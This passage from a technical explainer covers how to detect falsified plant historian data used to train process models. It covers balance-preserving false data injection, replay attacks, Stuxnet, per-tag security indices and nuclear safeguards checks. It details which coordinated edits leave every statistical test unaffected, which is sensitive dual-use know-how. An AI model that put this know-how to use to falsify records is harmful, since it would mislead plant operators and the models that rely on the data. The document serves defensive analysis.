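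A small bias in one direction is easier to detect by accumulating a signed statistic than a squared one. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, add up a squared statistic like γ, calculated from the residuals of a Kalman filter. They show that the allowance must be large enough to stop the sum from growing in normal operation. For the flowsheet's four balances, that means an allowance above 4. Raising tag 2 by 0.5 kg/s increases the average γ from 4 to only 4.17, so even with an allowance of 4.5 the sum would not keep growing. The measurement statistic for tag 2 is signed, and the same change shifts it by 0.41 standard deviations, so a CUSUM of that statistic with an allowance of 0.2 would keep rising. The squared statistic can, however, respond to errors that change sign.

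### A day of water in the tank

Flow errors accumulate in a tank's mass balance. Suppose a falsifier raises tag 0, the inflow to the feed tank, by 1 kg/s for 24 hours. The record then includes 86,400 kg (86.4 m³) of water that never arrived. If the tank has a cross-sectional area of 500 m², the recorded inflow implies that the level should have risen about 17 cm more than it did.

Random error can't explain a gap of that size. If the level gauge has a standard deviation of 1 mm and the flow meters give an independent reading every ten seconds, the combined standard deviation over the day is about 3 mm, so the discrepancy is almost 60 standard deviations. Even after one hour, the discrepancy would be 7.2 mm, or nearly five standard deviations for that hour.

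But an inflow meter that reads 1% too high at 100 kg/s adds the same 1 kg/s to the record without any falsification. It also produces a gap of 17 cm a day, with the same residual in every hour. Averaging removes random error, but not the falsification or the meter's bias.

This limits how small a falsification an analyst can distinguish from normal operation. Suppose the heater residual has the usual random standard deviation of 1.41 kg/s per reading, and honest bias varies between calibrations with a standard deviation of 0.6 kg/s, about 1% of the flow. The table shows how large a change in tag 2 must be to reach three standard deviations.

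| Independent readings averaged | Change needed without honest bias (kg/s) | Change needed with honest bias (kg/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 1.8 |

At one reading every ten seconds, 100 readings take less than 17 minutes. Further readings add little unless the analyst also reduces the uncertainty about honest bias, for example with a calibration record or a manual measurement of the tank.

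In the treatment plant's overall flow balance, Spindler and Vanrolleghem found an average error of −589 m³ a day, or −2.4% of the inflow, with a daily standard deviation of 848 m³. If the daily errors were independent, the average over 366 days would be about 13 standard errors from zero, and a significance test would decisively reject the record. Spindler and Vanrolleghem nevertheless considered the error small enough to neglect and suggested slightly miscalibrated meters as a possible cause. They argue that whether an error is acceptable for the intended use matters more than whether it is statistically significant.

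Comparing the imbalance between periods can help, because a constant bias cancels out. A sudden shift on a date with no recorded maintenance would deserve investigation. But the treatment plant's imbalance also varied, averaging −3.0% over about four months, then −0.3%, then −4.1% at the end of the year. A falsification that changed one flow by 2% would have been within that range. It might have improved the balance, since raising the recorded inflow by 2.4% all year would have made the annual totals agree almost exactly.

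## Falsified records that satisfy every balance

More precise meters would make a small or slow falsification easier to find, but they would not help detect one that preserves every balance, because it can be any size without changing a residual.

### The condition and its proof

Let y be the genuine record of one snapshot and δ the vector of changes that a falsifier makes to it. The analyst receives y + δ, and its residuals are

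A(y + δ) = Ay + Aδ.

If Aδ = 0, these equal the residuals of the genuine record. The global, nodal, measurement, likelihood ratio and principal component tests start from these residuals and from V, which the falsifier has not changed, and a CUSUM chart uses the same residuals. Every test therefore gives the same result as it would on the genuine record, including any false alarms.

Reconciliation doesn't remove the change either. Putting y + δ into the reconciliation formula gives x̂ + δ, so the reconciled flows contain the whole falsification.

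If Aδ is not zero, at least one residual changes, but part of the falsification may still be hidden. In the worked case, where tag 2 is raised by 5 kg/s, the errors that reconciliation spread across the six flows satisfy all four balances. These errors account for 8.3 of the change's squared size of 25, so only the remaining 16.7 reaches the global test. A coordinated change to several tags can be completely hidden.

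The same proof covers dynamic balances if A is replaced by the larger matrix that stacks the time steps. A falsifier who raises the recorded inflow to a tank must also change the recorded outflow or level. For nonlinear balances, the falsified values must satisfy the balance equations themselves, not just a linear approximation.

### The same result in power grids

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this result for electricity grids, extending a conference paper from 2009. Grid operators use meter readings to estimate the grid's state, which in the linear model used here means the voltage angle at each bus, or junction. The model is

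z = Hx + e,

where z holds the readings, x the state and e the random errors. The usual check compares the size of z − Hx̂ with a threshold. Liu and colleagues add a vector a to the readings and show that z − Hx̂ does not change if a = Hc for some vector c. The estimated state, meanwhile, shifts by c.

The two conditions describe the same set of changes, reconciliation through the equations that the flows must satisfy and state estimation through the patterns of readings that a possible state can produce. In the flowsheet, the flows in streams 2 and 3 determine the other four, so H has two columns, (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1). Both columns satisfy all four balances, and every balance-preserving change is a linear combination of them.

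Liu and colleagues simulated five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. The largest has 1,122 meters.

| What the attacker wants | Test grid | Meters to falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Any undetected error, with a free choice of meters | All five | 4 |
| A chosen error in one state variable | 300-bus | About 10 in most cases |
| Chosen errors in ten state variables | 300-bus | About 55 to 140 |
| A reasonable chance of success with randomly chosen meters | 118-bus and 300-bus | About 30% to 70% of all meters |

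The numbers are small because each meter depends on only a few neighbouring parts of the grid. Process plants are similar, since each stream connects only two units. The attacker's task was much harder when every other estimate had to stay unchanged. With 700 randomly chosen meters in the 300-bus grid, this was possible for only 13 to 16 individual variables. Independent evidence about some of a plant's flows should restrict a falsifier in a similar way.

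According to Liu and colleagues, an attacker must know the grid's current configuration, which changes often and is normally available only at control centres. The attacker must also tamper with meters, many of them in protected places, or alter the readings before the control centre uses them. Liu and colleagues consider both requirements difficult to meet. They also warn that their linear model is inaccurate for large grids, which may limit the attack's effect. *Toward Secure and Reliable Networked Control Systems* (Teixeira, 2011) extended the analysis to nonlinear estimators and to attackers with an inexact model.

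Both requirements are probably easier to meet in a plant's archive. Pipes move less often than grid switches, so an old flow diagram may still be correct, and someone can edit a database without visiting a meter. Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, suggest that coordinating false readings across many controllers in a running plant may be too difficult, partly because the unusual messages between machines would attract attention. A historian, by contrast, keeps all the tags in one place. Cary and Cebul also describe researchers who modelled a water treatment testbed from historian data alone, so access to the archive may also provide the process knowledge.

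### A false split in the flowsheet

Suppose the true flows in the flowsheet are 100, 64, 36, 64, 36 and 100 kg/s, and someone adds 5 kg/s to the recorded values for tags 1, 2, 4 and 6. The record then shows 105, 69, 36, 69, 36 and 105 kg/s. All four balances close, so the tests raise no alarm. In the earlier example of a coordinated change, the falsifier left tag 6 unchanged, and the tests raised an alarm but identified the wrong tag.

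A model trained on this record would learn that the heater receives 0.657 of the feed instead of the true 0.64. If a controller used that model to send 70 kg/s through the heater, it would set the feed to 106.5 kg/s when 109.4 kg/s was needed, and the heater would receive only 68.2 kg/s. Collecting more of the same data would reduce the model's estimated uncertainty without correcting the split.

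The customer's own readings of stream 6 could expose this falsification, because they would still show 100 kg/s. They would not expose a record of 100, 69, 31, 69, 31, 100, which also satisfies every balance and gives a split of 0.69, because it leaves the feed and the product unchanged. The analyst therefore also needs outside evidence about the flows inside the plant, such as the temperatures in an energy balance.

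Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, is a real case of attackers falsifying related measurements to avoid detection. One version raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges by blocking the outflow. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the attackers also had to compromise the pressure sensors on the feed, product and waste lines, because those readings would otherwise have triggered an alarm. He assumes, with some uncertainty, that they did this by altering the sensors' calibration, and he thinks such precise changes required deep knowledge of the plant.

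### When the falsifier gets the balances slightly wrong

A falsifier with an inaccurate model cannot fully hide the falsification. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) analyses an attacker whose model is the true one multiplied by a factor α. A fraction 1 − α of the attack's effect remains in the residual, and the chance of detection depends on the size of that remainder relative to the noise.

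Suppose the flowsheet's falsifier adds 5 kg/s to tags 1, 2 and 6 but only 4.5 kg/s to tag 4. The heater's residual is then +0.5 kg/s and the mixer's is −0.5 kg/s, the same as if meter 4 read 0.5 kg/s too low and the rest were right. As with the earlier bias of this size, the discrepancy would almost certainly go undetected in a single snapshot but would probably show in an average of 100. An analyst who responded by adding 0.5 kg/s to tag 4 would make the false records balance. A small, persistent error in one tag is therefore a reason to check its neighbours against outside evidence as well.

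A falsifier might also learn the balances from the archive. *Modeling and performance evaluation of stealthy false data injection attacks* (2016) tests attacks built from patterns that principal component analysis finds in past grid measurements. A single ordinary gross error in those measurements made the attack detectable. In one example, the test statistic was about 5,330, against a threshold of 57. Ordinary faults in an archive may therefore partly protect against a falsifier who uses this method, but not against one who has the flow diagram.

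### Closing a balance that should not close

Some falsifiers want to hide a real loss. In the earlier example of a 6 kg/s heater leak, the genuine record was 100, 64, 36, 58, 36, 94. Adding 6 kg/s to tags 4 and 6 restores the record of a healthy plant. This change does not satisfy Aδ = 0, but it brings the heater's residual to zero, so the falsified record passes the tests more easily than the genuine one.

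*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) cites a case of this type, in which attackers pumped water out of an irrigation system while false level readings hid the loss. An archive analyst could look for evidence of the loss in other records, such as repair orders or downstream stock counts. A balance that closes well during a known leak would be particularly suspicious.

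### What other kinds of falsification require

Teixeira and colleagues compare attacks by how much the attacker must know about the system, which data they must be able to read, and which signals they must be able to change. Their framework concerns live control systems, but the same criteria apply to an archive. The next table adapts them to six ways of misleading a model.

| Method | Effect on the residuals | Knowledge needed | Access needed |
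|---|---|---|---|
| Balance-preserving change | None | The balances | Edit several related tags |
| Scaling all flows | Multiplies them by the same factor | Which tags record flows | Edit every flow tag |
| Replaying old data | Replaces them with older genuine ones | Almost none | Read and edit every tag in the balances |
| Changes within the noise | Too small to stand out | Meter precision and test settings | Edit as few as one tag |
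| Changing a tag outside the balances | None | What the model will use the tag for | Edit that tag or its source |
| Selecting unrepresentative data | None | Which conditions the model needs to learn | Choose what to export |

### Scaling every flow

If a falsifier multiplies every flow by a factor s, the residuals become sAy and γ changes by a factor of s². Raising all six flowsheet tags by 5% would increase the global test's alarm rate from 5% to about 7.2%. Over 1,000 independent snapshots, the analyst would expect about 72 alarms instead of 50. But an error of a few per cent in the assumed standard deviations would have the same effect, so it makes more sense to compare the scatter of the residuals with that of neighbouring segments.

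The split would still be 0.64, so a model of the split would be unaffected. Errors would appear in models that relate flow to something else. If someone had raised the flows by 5% but not the heater's energy use, a model would learn that heating each kilogram takes almost 5% less energy than it really does.

To expose the change, the analyst needs a measurement with a scale independent of the recorded flows. The level in the feed tank from the dynamic example works while the tank is draining. With no inflow and a true outflow of 100 kg/s, the level falls 72 cm in an hour. A recorded outflow of 105 kg/s implies a fall of 75.6 cm, and a gauge with a standard deviation of 1 mm can easily detect the difference. The level cannot expose the change while equal flows enter and leave, because scaling both still gives a net flow of zero. Delivery weights, invoices and the maximum capacity of a pump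 can provide other checks. Even a clear mismatch would not prove falsification, since a wrong density could also explain it.

### Replaying genuine old data

If someone replaces this month's readings with last month's in every tag, the new record has last month's residuals. Those residuals pass the tests because the readings came from a working plant. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) notes that an attacker can do this without detailed knowledge of the system's parameters or control logic.

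*Blockchain Based Decentralized Replay Attack Detection for Large Scale Power Systems* (2020) explains that detectors based on a physical model perform poorly against replay attacks because the old data often match the model's estimates. *Chaotic Masking Protocol for Secure Communication and Attack Detection in Remote Estimation* (2024) gives a short proof for a simple case, in which a linear system and its estimator have both settled into a steady state before the attacker starts recording. The replayed readings then equal the estimator's predictions, so the difference between them stays at zero.

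According to Langner, the version of Stuxnet that raised the pressure in the centrifuges recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop throughout the attack. He says many accounts wrongly attribute this feature to the later version, which changed the centrifuges' speed. That version suspended the normal control code, so any monitoring software would have kept receiving the last genuine speeds. Because the speed was normally constant, these frozen values would have looked right.

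In an archive, a replay is easiest to spot at the edges of the copied segment. Suppose the feed tank's level is 3.00 m just before the edge and the copied data start at 3.12 m. On a tank of 500 m², that is an extra 60,000 kg of water. Gaining that much between two readings ten seconds apart would take a net inflow of 6,000 kg/s, but the plant's feed is about 100 kg/s. Flow tags may also jump together faster than the valves could move. The analyst should therefore run the dynamic balances across segment boundaries as well as inside the segments. This check fails if the plant's condition happened to be the same on both sides of each edge.

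Exact repetition is another sign, because random noise rarely repeats exactly. If the historian stores the six flows to the nearest 0.1 kg/s and the plant runs steadily, two unrelated snapshots agree in all six tags about once in two billion comparisons. A year of ten-second data contains about five trillion pairs of snapshots, so roughly 2,500 pairs would match by chance, but even one repeated sequence of two consecutive snapshots would be very unlikely. Interpolated data need more care, since flat or straight stretches can match without falsification.

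Examining the noise would not be enough without also looking for repeated stretches of data. *NoiSense* (2017) identifies sensors by the pattern of their noise, which an attacker disturbs by altering the readings. It lists replay among its limits, because replayed data carries the sensor's genuine noise. Historian compression would also remove much of the noise the method needs.

Records of events outside the copied tags can also help expose falsified data. If the operators' log shows a change of set point at 14:00 and none of the flows respond, either the log or the flow record is wrong. Some plants could create such evidence by adding a small random signal, called a watermark, to the control commands. Data replayed later would not show the plant's response to the current watermark. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* notes that watermarking increases the control cost and describes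 earlier work that reduces this cost by adding the signal only periodically.

Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues make a broader case for such active methods in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*. They show that passively analysing data can be ineffective when an attacker knows the model and can access some of the input and output channels. A plant cannot add a watermark to data it has already recorded, but it can watermark future training data, provided that it keeps its record of the signal somewhere the falsifier cannot edit.

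### Staying within the noise

A falsifier can also break the balances by less than the tests can detect. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes attacks that cause no alarms from attacks that cause alarms at the normal rate.

A long record with no alarms is unusual. With a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of no alarms in 100 independent genuine snapshots is 0.6%. The analyst should therefore test for too few alarms as well as too many, after checking that Σ isn't too large. Counting alarms won't detect a falsifier who has matched the normal alarm rate. The analyst can still compare the whole distribution of residuals with that of a verified period, and use signed averages and CUSUM charts, which limit how far a falsifier can shift a residual over a long time without being detected.

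Cary and Cebul describe an experiment in which researchers trained one neural network to produce false sensor readings and another to act as the intrusion detector. The first network learned to keep its readings below the real detector's alarm threshold, and the attacks succeeded on a water treatment testbed and a gas pipeline testbed. Cary and Cebul point out that a more sensitive detector might have left too little room for the false readings to cause harm. Sensitivity offers less protection for training data, because a small error in one direction can bias a model without bringing the plant near an unsafe condition.

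Liu and colleagues also studied attackers who exploit the errors that a detector tolerates. An attacker limited to at most 10% of the meters could still alter the estimates, even when a perfectly hidden change was impossible. The combined error was more than ten times as large in the 300-bus grid as in the 9-bus grid, although part of the increase came from adding up errors over more variables. More tags do not necessarily make tolerated errors harmless in a large plant.

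### Tags outside every balance

If a tag appears in none of the balances, its column in A contains only zeros, so a change of any size to that tag satisfies Aδ = 0. Valve positions, vibration readings and quality measurements are often such tags. The most serious case may be the laboratory results used as labels, the correct answers from which a soft sensor learns. A plant that tests its product three times a day has about 1,100 labels a year, compared with more than three million ten-second flow snapshots, so changing a few dozen labels could matter.

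Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, studied how changes to archived data affect a model fitted by least squares. In one example, the next value of a variable depends on its present value (coefficient 0.7) and on a control input (coefficient 0.5). Russo replaced the recorded input with unrelated random values that had the same distribution. Tests of the input record alone could not reveal the substitution, but the estimated effect of the input fell towards zero as the amount of data increased.

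The relationship between the two records did reveal a problem. Russo calculated an F-statistic, which is larger when the model explains more of the variation in the data. With 1,000 samples, it was 233 for the genuine record and 0.15 for the altered one. An engineer who knows that the input should affect the process would find the second result hard to believe. Laboratory results can be checked in an equivalent way by testing whether they still vary with conditions known to affect them, which they won't if someone has shuffled the labels.

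A constant bias would pass this check. If a falsifier raised every concentration by 2%, the labels would still rise and fall with the process, and a soft sensor trained on them would read 2% too high. Retests of stored samples, a customer's analysis of the same batches, or the laboratory instrument's files could expose the bias. If concentrations are measured at several points, a component balance can also include the labels.

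Russo recommends combining prior knowledge of the system with statistical tests that don't depend on it, because that knowledge may be biased. He finds that even a small change can be detected if it alters patterns that the tests measure.

### True but unrepresentative data

A record can also mislead a model when every value in it is true. Such a record contains no δ, so it is not falsified in the sense used here, but someone may still have chosen the data to mislead. Suppose the flowsheet's split is 0.64 at a feed of 100 kg/s but falls to 0.58 at 130 kg/s. If the exported data include only feeds between 95 and 105 kg/s, a model that extends the 0.64 split to 130 kg/s would predict 83.2 kg/s through the heater, while the true flow would be 75.4 kg/s.

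Russo's analysis explains why a lack of variety is harmful even without such a change in behaviour. The error of a least squares estimate depends on the size of the disturbances relative to the range of conditions the data cover, so a narrower range can allow a larger error. In a straight-line fit with the same number of readings and the same noise, data covering one-sixth of the normal range of feeds give a slope with six times the standard error.

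The analyst can check for a selective export by comparing its timestamps with the full historian and asking about any gaps. Production reports, shift logs and energy bills can show whether the plant ran at loads that are missing from the data. If the export covers every hour and the plant ran only near 100 kg/s, nobody has hidden anything, but the training data still don't show how the split behaves at 130 kg/s.

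## How much redundancy the screen needs

A change that satisfies every balance (Aδ = 0) does not affect the residuals, but a falsifier usually has to alter several tags to make such a change. The number of tags depends on which streams have meters and how the streams connect.

### The minimum falsification count

The minimum falsification count, d, is the smallest number of tags that someone can change together with every balance still closing. The flowsheet has three loops of four tags each: tags 1, 2, 4 and 6; tags 1, 3, 5 and 6; and tags 2, 3, 4 and 5. Changing the four tags in one loop can preserve every balance, and any other balance-preserving change alters all six tags, so d is 4.

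If random error is negligible, two rules follow:

- Any change to d − 1 tags or fewer disturbs at least one balance.
- If the analyst can assume that no more than (d − 1)/2 tags are false, rounded down, the residuals show which ones and by how much.

The first rule is the definition of d. For the second, suppose two different explanations fit the same residuals and each involves at most t false tags. The difference between them is a change that satisfies every balance and involves at most 2t tags. If 2t is less than d, no such change exists, so only one explanation with at most t false tags can fit. In the flowsheet, t is 1.

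Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, prove an equivalent rule for control systems, using ideas from error-correcting codes. An estimator can correct any q false sensors only if every pair of different system states gives different readings on more than 2q sensors. The number of correctable sensors is therefore always less than half the total. Almost all linear systems reach that limit, which is two for six sensors, if the sensors record for long enough. The flowsheet allows only one because each of its balances involves two or three streams.

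Removing meters lowers the count:

| Streams with meters | Balances left | d | A smallest hidden change | False tags always detected | False tags always identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 4 | 4 | Tags 1, 2, 4 and 6 | Up to 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 | Tags 1, 2 and 4 | Up to 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2 | 2 | Tags 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | Tag 1 alone | 0 | 0 |

Without meter 6, a falsifier can raise tags 1, 2 and 4 together without making them inconsistent with any other tag. This is why those tags passed in the earlier coordinated case once the analyst deleted tag 6.

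With meters on streams 1, 2, 3 and 5, the balances detect any single false tag but don't always show which tag it is. A reading 5 kg/s too high on tag 1 gives the same residuals as a reading 5 kg/s too low on tag 2.

The second rule gives a worst-case guarantee, and the analyst may do better. In the earlier example where a falsifier raised tag 2 by 8 kg/s and tag 3 by 4 kg/s, serial elimination found both, although the rule guarantees only one. Every other explanation of that record needs at least three false tags. But choosing the explanation with the fewest false tags is safe only if the falsifier changed few tags.

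The assumption that random error is negligible is also strong, because a test on a single snapshot usually misses small changes. The count therefore describes what a test on long averages could detect, and only if the meters have no constant bias large enough to hide the change.

### A count for each tag

A single figure for the whole plant can hide large differences between tags. Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson's *On Security Indices for State Estimators in Power Networks* gives each measurement in an electricity grid its own security index, which is the smallest number of measurements an attacker must change to falsify that one without increasing the risk of an alarm. The lowest index in the system is d.

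Sandberg and Teixeira (2016), in *From Control System Security Indices to Attack Identifiability*, extend both rules to individual signals. An attacker who can change q signals can hide a change to a given signal only if q is at least that signal's index. An error in the signal is always identifiable only if q is less than half its index. In the flowsheet without meters 4 and 6, tags 1 and 2 have an index of 2, while tags 3 and 5 have an index of 3. If only one tag is false, the analyst can therefore always recognise an error in tag 3 or tag 5, but can't tell an error in tag 1 from one in tag 2.

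For mass balances, the index is easy to calculate. The analyst looks for another route between the two ends of a stream, choosing the one with the fewest metered streams. The route can pass through the environment node and ignore the direction of flow. The index is the number of metered streams on that route plus one. Standard shortest-path software can do this for a large plant. For general linear systems, Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues (2014) show in *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* that calculating the index is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They also identify power-grid cases that can be solved efficiently, including grids where every flow is measured.

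### Why counting redundant meters can mislead

Suppose the plant buys two more flow meters. If it installs them as second meters on streams 1 and 6, it has eight redundant measurements and six independent balances, but d stays at 4 because a falsifier can still move recorded flow from the bypass to the heater by changing only tags 2, 3, 4 and 5. Installing them on streams 2 and 3 instead gives the same counts but raises d to 5, which is enough to identify two false tags rather than one.

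Adding redundant meters can even lower d. If the screen also covers a cooling-water pipe with a meter at each end, those two meters are redundant, but someone can raise both readings together. The plant's d then falls to 2, although the original six tags are no easier to falsify. This is a good reason to report the index of each tag the model will use, not just the overall minimum.

Sandberg and colleagues found the same problem with conventional redundancy measures. In one of their examples, a small grid has five power measurements and three unknown voltage angles. Four of the measurements are redundant, and the estimate of one of them uses all four, yet an attacker can falsify that measurement by changing only one other. The five measurements have indices of 2, 3, 3, 1 and 2, and the non-redundant measurement is the one with an index of 1.

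They then examined a standard 14-bus grid with 54 measurements and 13 unknowns. For each measurement, they counted how many measurements were closely tied to it in the estimator, and found no simple connection between that count and the number of measurements an attacker would have to change. More redundancy did force the attacker to make larger changes in total. Larger changes might be easier to catch in other ways, such as checks against physical limits, but someone editing a database can enter a large number as easily as a small one.

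Teixeira calculated the indices for a 40-branch benchmark grid, first with its usual measurements and then with every possible measurement. The extra measurements raised the indices, which means falsification became harder, but an attacker could still falsify every measurement they could before.

### Energy and component balances

An energy balance adds temperature and power records to the screen. Suppose the heater now warms its water from 20°C to 60°C, rather than to 80°C as before, the bypass stays at 20°C, and heat losses are negligible. Heating 64 kg/s takes about 10,700 kW, and the mixed stream is at 45.6°C. The plant records the heater's power, the feed temperature, and the temperatures of streams 4 and 6.

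If a falsifier adds 5 kg/s to tags 1, 2, 4 and 6, the mass balances close. But heating 69 kg/s by 40°C would take about 11,540 kW, and the mixed stream would be at 46.3°C. The falsifier could close the energy balances too by changing the recorded power and mixed temperature to those values, which means altering six tags instead of four.

A false split requires changing only five tags. Suppose the falsifier raises tags 2 and 4 by 5 kg/s and lowers tags 3 and 5 by 5 kg/s. The total flow and the heater's power are unchanged, so the mixed temperature is still right. The only other change needed is to lower the recorded temperature of stream 4 from 60°C to 57.1°C. Raising the recorded flow around the bypass loop also takes five tags, because the heater's balance is unaffected and only the mixed temperature has to change.

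The energy balances therefore raise the index of every flow tag from 4 to 5. But the overall d falls from 4 to 3, because someone can raise all three recorded temperatures by the same amount without disturbing any balance. Such a change would matter if a model used the absolute temperatures.

The count also doesn't reflect how noisy the extra evidence is. The false flow of 69 kg/s leaves a gap of about 840 kW if the recorded power is unchanged. With standard deviations of 0.5°C for each thermometer, 1 kg/s for the flow meter and 2% for the power meter, that gap is about 2.5 standard deviations in one snapshot. Averaging over snapshots would reduce random error but would not remove a constant bias. If the thermometer on stream 4 always reads 1°C too high, that error alone accounts for almost a third of the gap.

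A component balance helps only where streams differ in composition. At the splitter, all three streams have the same composition, so the component balance is just the mass balance multiplied by a constant. It could help at the mixer if the plant added a small dose of a chemical after the heater. Suppose this gives a concentration of 1.00% in stream 4, none in stream 5 and 0.64% in stream 6. A false split with 69 kg/s in stream 4 implies 0.69% in stream 6, so the falsifier has to change one of the concentrations too. The concentrations are easier to falsify, because raising both by the same percentage keeps the balance closed.

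### Correlations learned from the data

Some tags appear in no balance, so adding flow meters does not help to check them. For example, the feed pump's power draw may not appear in the mass balances, but it rises with the flow in stream 1. The analyst can fit a model of this relationship to past data and then check whether a segment follows it.

Krotofil (2023), in *Security of Cyber Physical Systems*, defines veracity as the property that data truthfully reflect the physical world. Ordinary IT security does not guarantee veracity. A digital signature can show that nobody altered a reading after a device signed it, but the reading may already have been false. For example, Krotofil cites researchers who disturbed a car's wheel-speed sensors by manipulating their physical surroundings. Krotofil proposes a check based on the process itself, which groups related sensors into clusters and looks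 for spoofed signals using entropy, a measure of how much a signal varies and how unpredictable it is.

A learned relationship can raise the count just as another meter can. If the pump's power closely follows stream 1, anyone who raises tag 1 has to change the power as well, so the index of tag 1 rises from 4 to 5. But d stays at 4, because a false split through tags 2, 3, 4 and 5 leaves the feed unchanged.

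Learned relationships are weaker evidence than balances. Falsified data can distort them, just as it can distort an estimate of Σ, and a genuine relationship can end for an ordinary reason. For example, if a controller keeps the bypass at 36% of the feed, tags 1 and 3 rise and fall together. An operator who changes the target breaks that pattern without falsifying anything, but mass is still conserved. It makes sense to fit these models on the verified period and to treat a broken correlation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of falsification.

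### Records the falsifier cannot change

Another way to protect a tag is to keep a record of it that the falsifier cannot edit. In the coordinated case, the falsifier raised tags 1, 2 and 4 by 5 kg/s, and the tests flagged tag 6 instead. If the customer's readings confirm tag 6 and the mixer isn't leaking, tag 1 must be 5 kg/s too high. The analyst still can't tell whether tags 2 and 4 or tags 3 and 5 are also false, but a protected reading of stream 2 would show which pair is.

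Dán and Sandberg, in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, show that if an attacker can reach each meter separately, the number of measurements that need protection equals the number of unknowns in the system's state. The protected measurements must determine the whole state by themselves. The flowsheet has two independent flows, so two protected tags are enough if the analyst chooses them well. With tags 2 and 6 protected, every other flow can be calculated, including 100 − 64 = 36 kg/s for the bypass. Tags 1 and 6 would be a poor choice because they record the same flow, so someone could still falsify the split.

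When protecting enough measurements is too expensive, Dán and Sandberg suggest finding the attacks that need the fewest changes, protecting the measurement that appears most often in those attacks, and repeating until the budget runs out. In the flowsheet, each tag appears in two of the three smallest hidden changes, so any tag is a reasonable first choice. If the plant protects tag 6 first, only the loop through tags 2, 3, 4 and 5 remains, and protecting any one of those four breaks it.

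A physical fact can also serve as a protected measurement. In Teixeira's benchmark grid, some points cannot supply or consume power, so the calculation treats their zero readings as tamper-proof. In a plant, a pipe that a maintenance crew has blanked off must have zero flow, even if the historian shows otherwise.

The table compares these additions. It gives the number of tags that someone has to change for each type of falsification.

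| Evidence available | More flow through the heater | More flow through the bypass | False split, same feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six flow meters | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second meters on streams 1 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Second meters on streams 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Heater power and three temperatures | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Two concentrations at the mixer | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Feed pump power | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Tag 6 protected | Always detected | Always detected | 4 |
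| Tags 2 and 6 protected | Always detected | Always detected | Always detected |

Only protecting a record makes a hidden change impossible, again ignoring random error. This is hard to arrange for an old archive because the protected record must already exist. Energy records are often the easiest addition to start with, because many plants already store heater power and temperatures.

### Tags behind one account

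The counts so far treat each tag as a separate obstacle, which is realistic if the falsifier has to tamper with one meter at a time. But someone with an administrator's account on the historian can edit four tags almost as easily as one, so those four should count as a single obstacle.

Dán and Sandberg allow for this by grouping measurements into blocks. An attacker who breaks into one block can change everything in it, so the index becomes the smallest number of blocks the attacker must break into. In a grid, a block might be all the measurements that pass through the same substation's data unit. In a plant, it could be all the tags that share a controller, a login or a database.

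The grouping makes a large difference in the flowsheet:

| Who can edit which tags | Accounts needed for a hidden change |
|---|---|
| A different account for each tag | 4 |
| One account for tags 1, 2 and 3, another for tags 4, 5 and 6 | 2 |
| One account for tags 1 and 6, another for tags 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 1 |
| One account for all six | 1 |

The second and third arrangements both have two accounts, but only the second splits every loop between them. Dividing access so that no account controls a whole loop would be sensible.

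The route the data take also matters. *Network-layer Protection Schemes against Stealth Attacks on State Estimators in Power Systems*, by Vuković, Sou and colleagues, examines grids in which measurements travel to the control centre through other substations. It assumes that each substation sends its data along the shortest route, without authentication or physical protection. In a 118-bus grid, an attacker could falsify any one of 374 measurements without detection by compromising a single substation. Another 78 measurements required two substations, and 11 required three. In a 300-bus grid, one substation was enough for any one of 975 measurements.

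Many archives probably have the same weakness. Even if separate controllers collect tags 1 to 3 and tags 4 to 6, both sets may pass through one site historian and end up in one exported file. Someone who edits that file needs only one account, even if an intruder in the control network might need two. Authentication protects data only from the point where it is applied. Vuković and colleagues note that a device that authenticates data after they leave a substation's data unit does not help against an attacker inside the substation. Similarly, signing the exported file protects it against later edits but not against false values already in the historian.

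The same caution applies to the energy records and second meters in the earlier table. If they share an account with the flow tags, they give the analyst more ways to catch faulty instruments and careless falsifiers, but someone who knows the balances can still use that one account to falsify all the records consistently.

### How nuclear inspectors check declared figures

Nuclear safeguards inspectors face a similar problem, because a plant operator who has diverted material also supplies the accounts they use to look for the loss. *Nuclear material accountancy and data verification (the muf-d-problem)* describes the agreed procedure. The operator provides all the data for the material balance, and the inspectors check those data against independent measurements. If they find no significant difference, they draw up the balance from the operator's figures.

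The procedure needs two statistical tests. One uses a statistic called D to compare the nuclear operator's values with the inspectors'. The other examines the material unaccounted for (MUF), which is the opening inventory plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing inventory. Testing MUF alone would not be enough, because an operator could falsify the closing inventory to make the balance close. Similarly, someone could hide a leak in industrial data by raising the tag values downstream of it.

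Inspectors cannot remeasure everything, so they take a sample. According to *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests*, the International Atomic Energy Agency designs its sampling plans to reach a specified probability of detecting falsification. The usual plans test each item separately and raise an alarm if the declared and measured values differ by more than a threshold. This makes a few large falsifications easier to catch than many small ones. The paper analyses plans that also test D, a statistic that combines the differences across many items, so that small falsifications add up.

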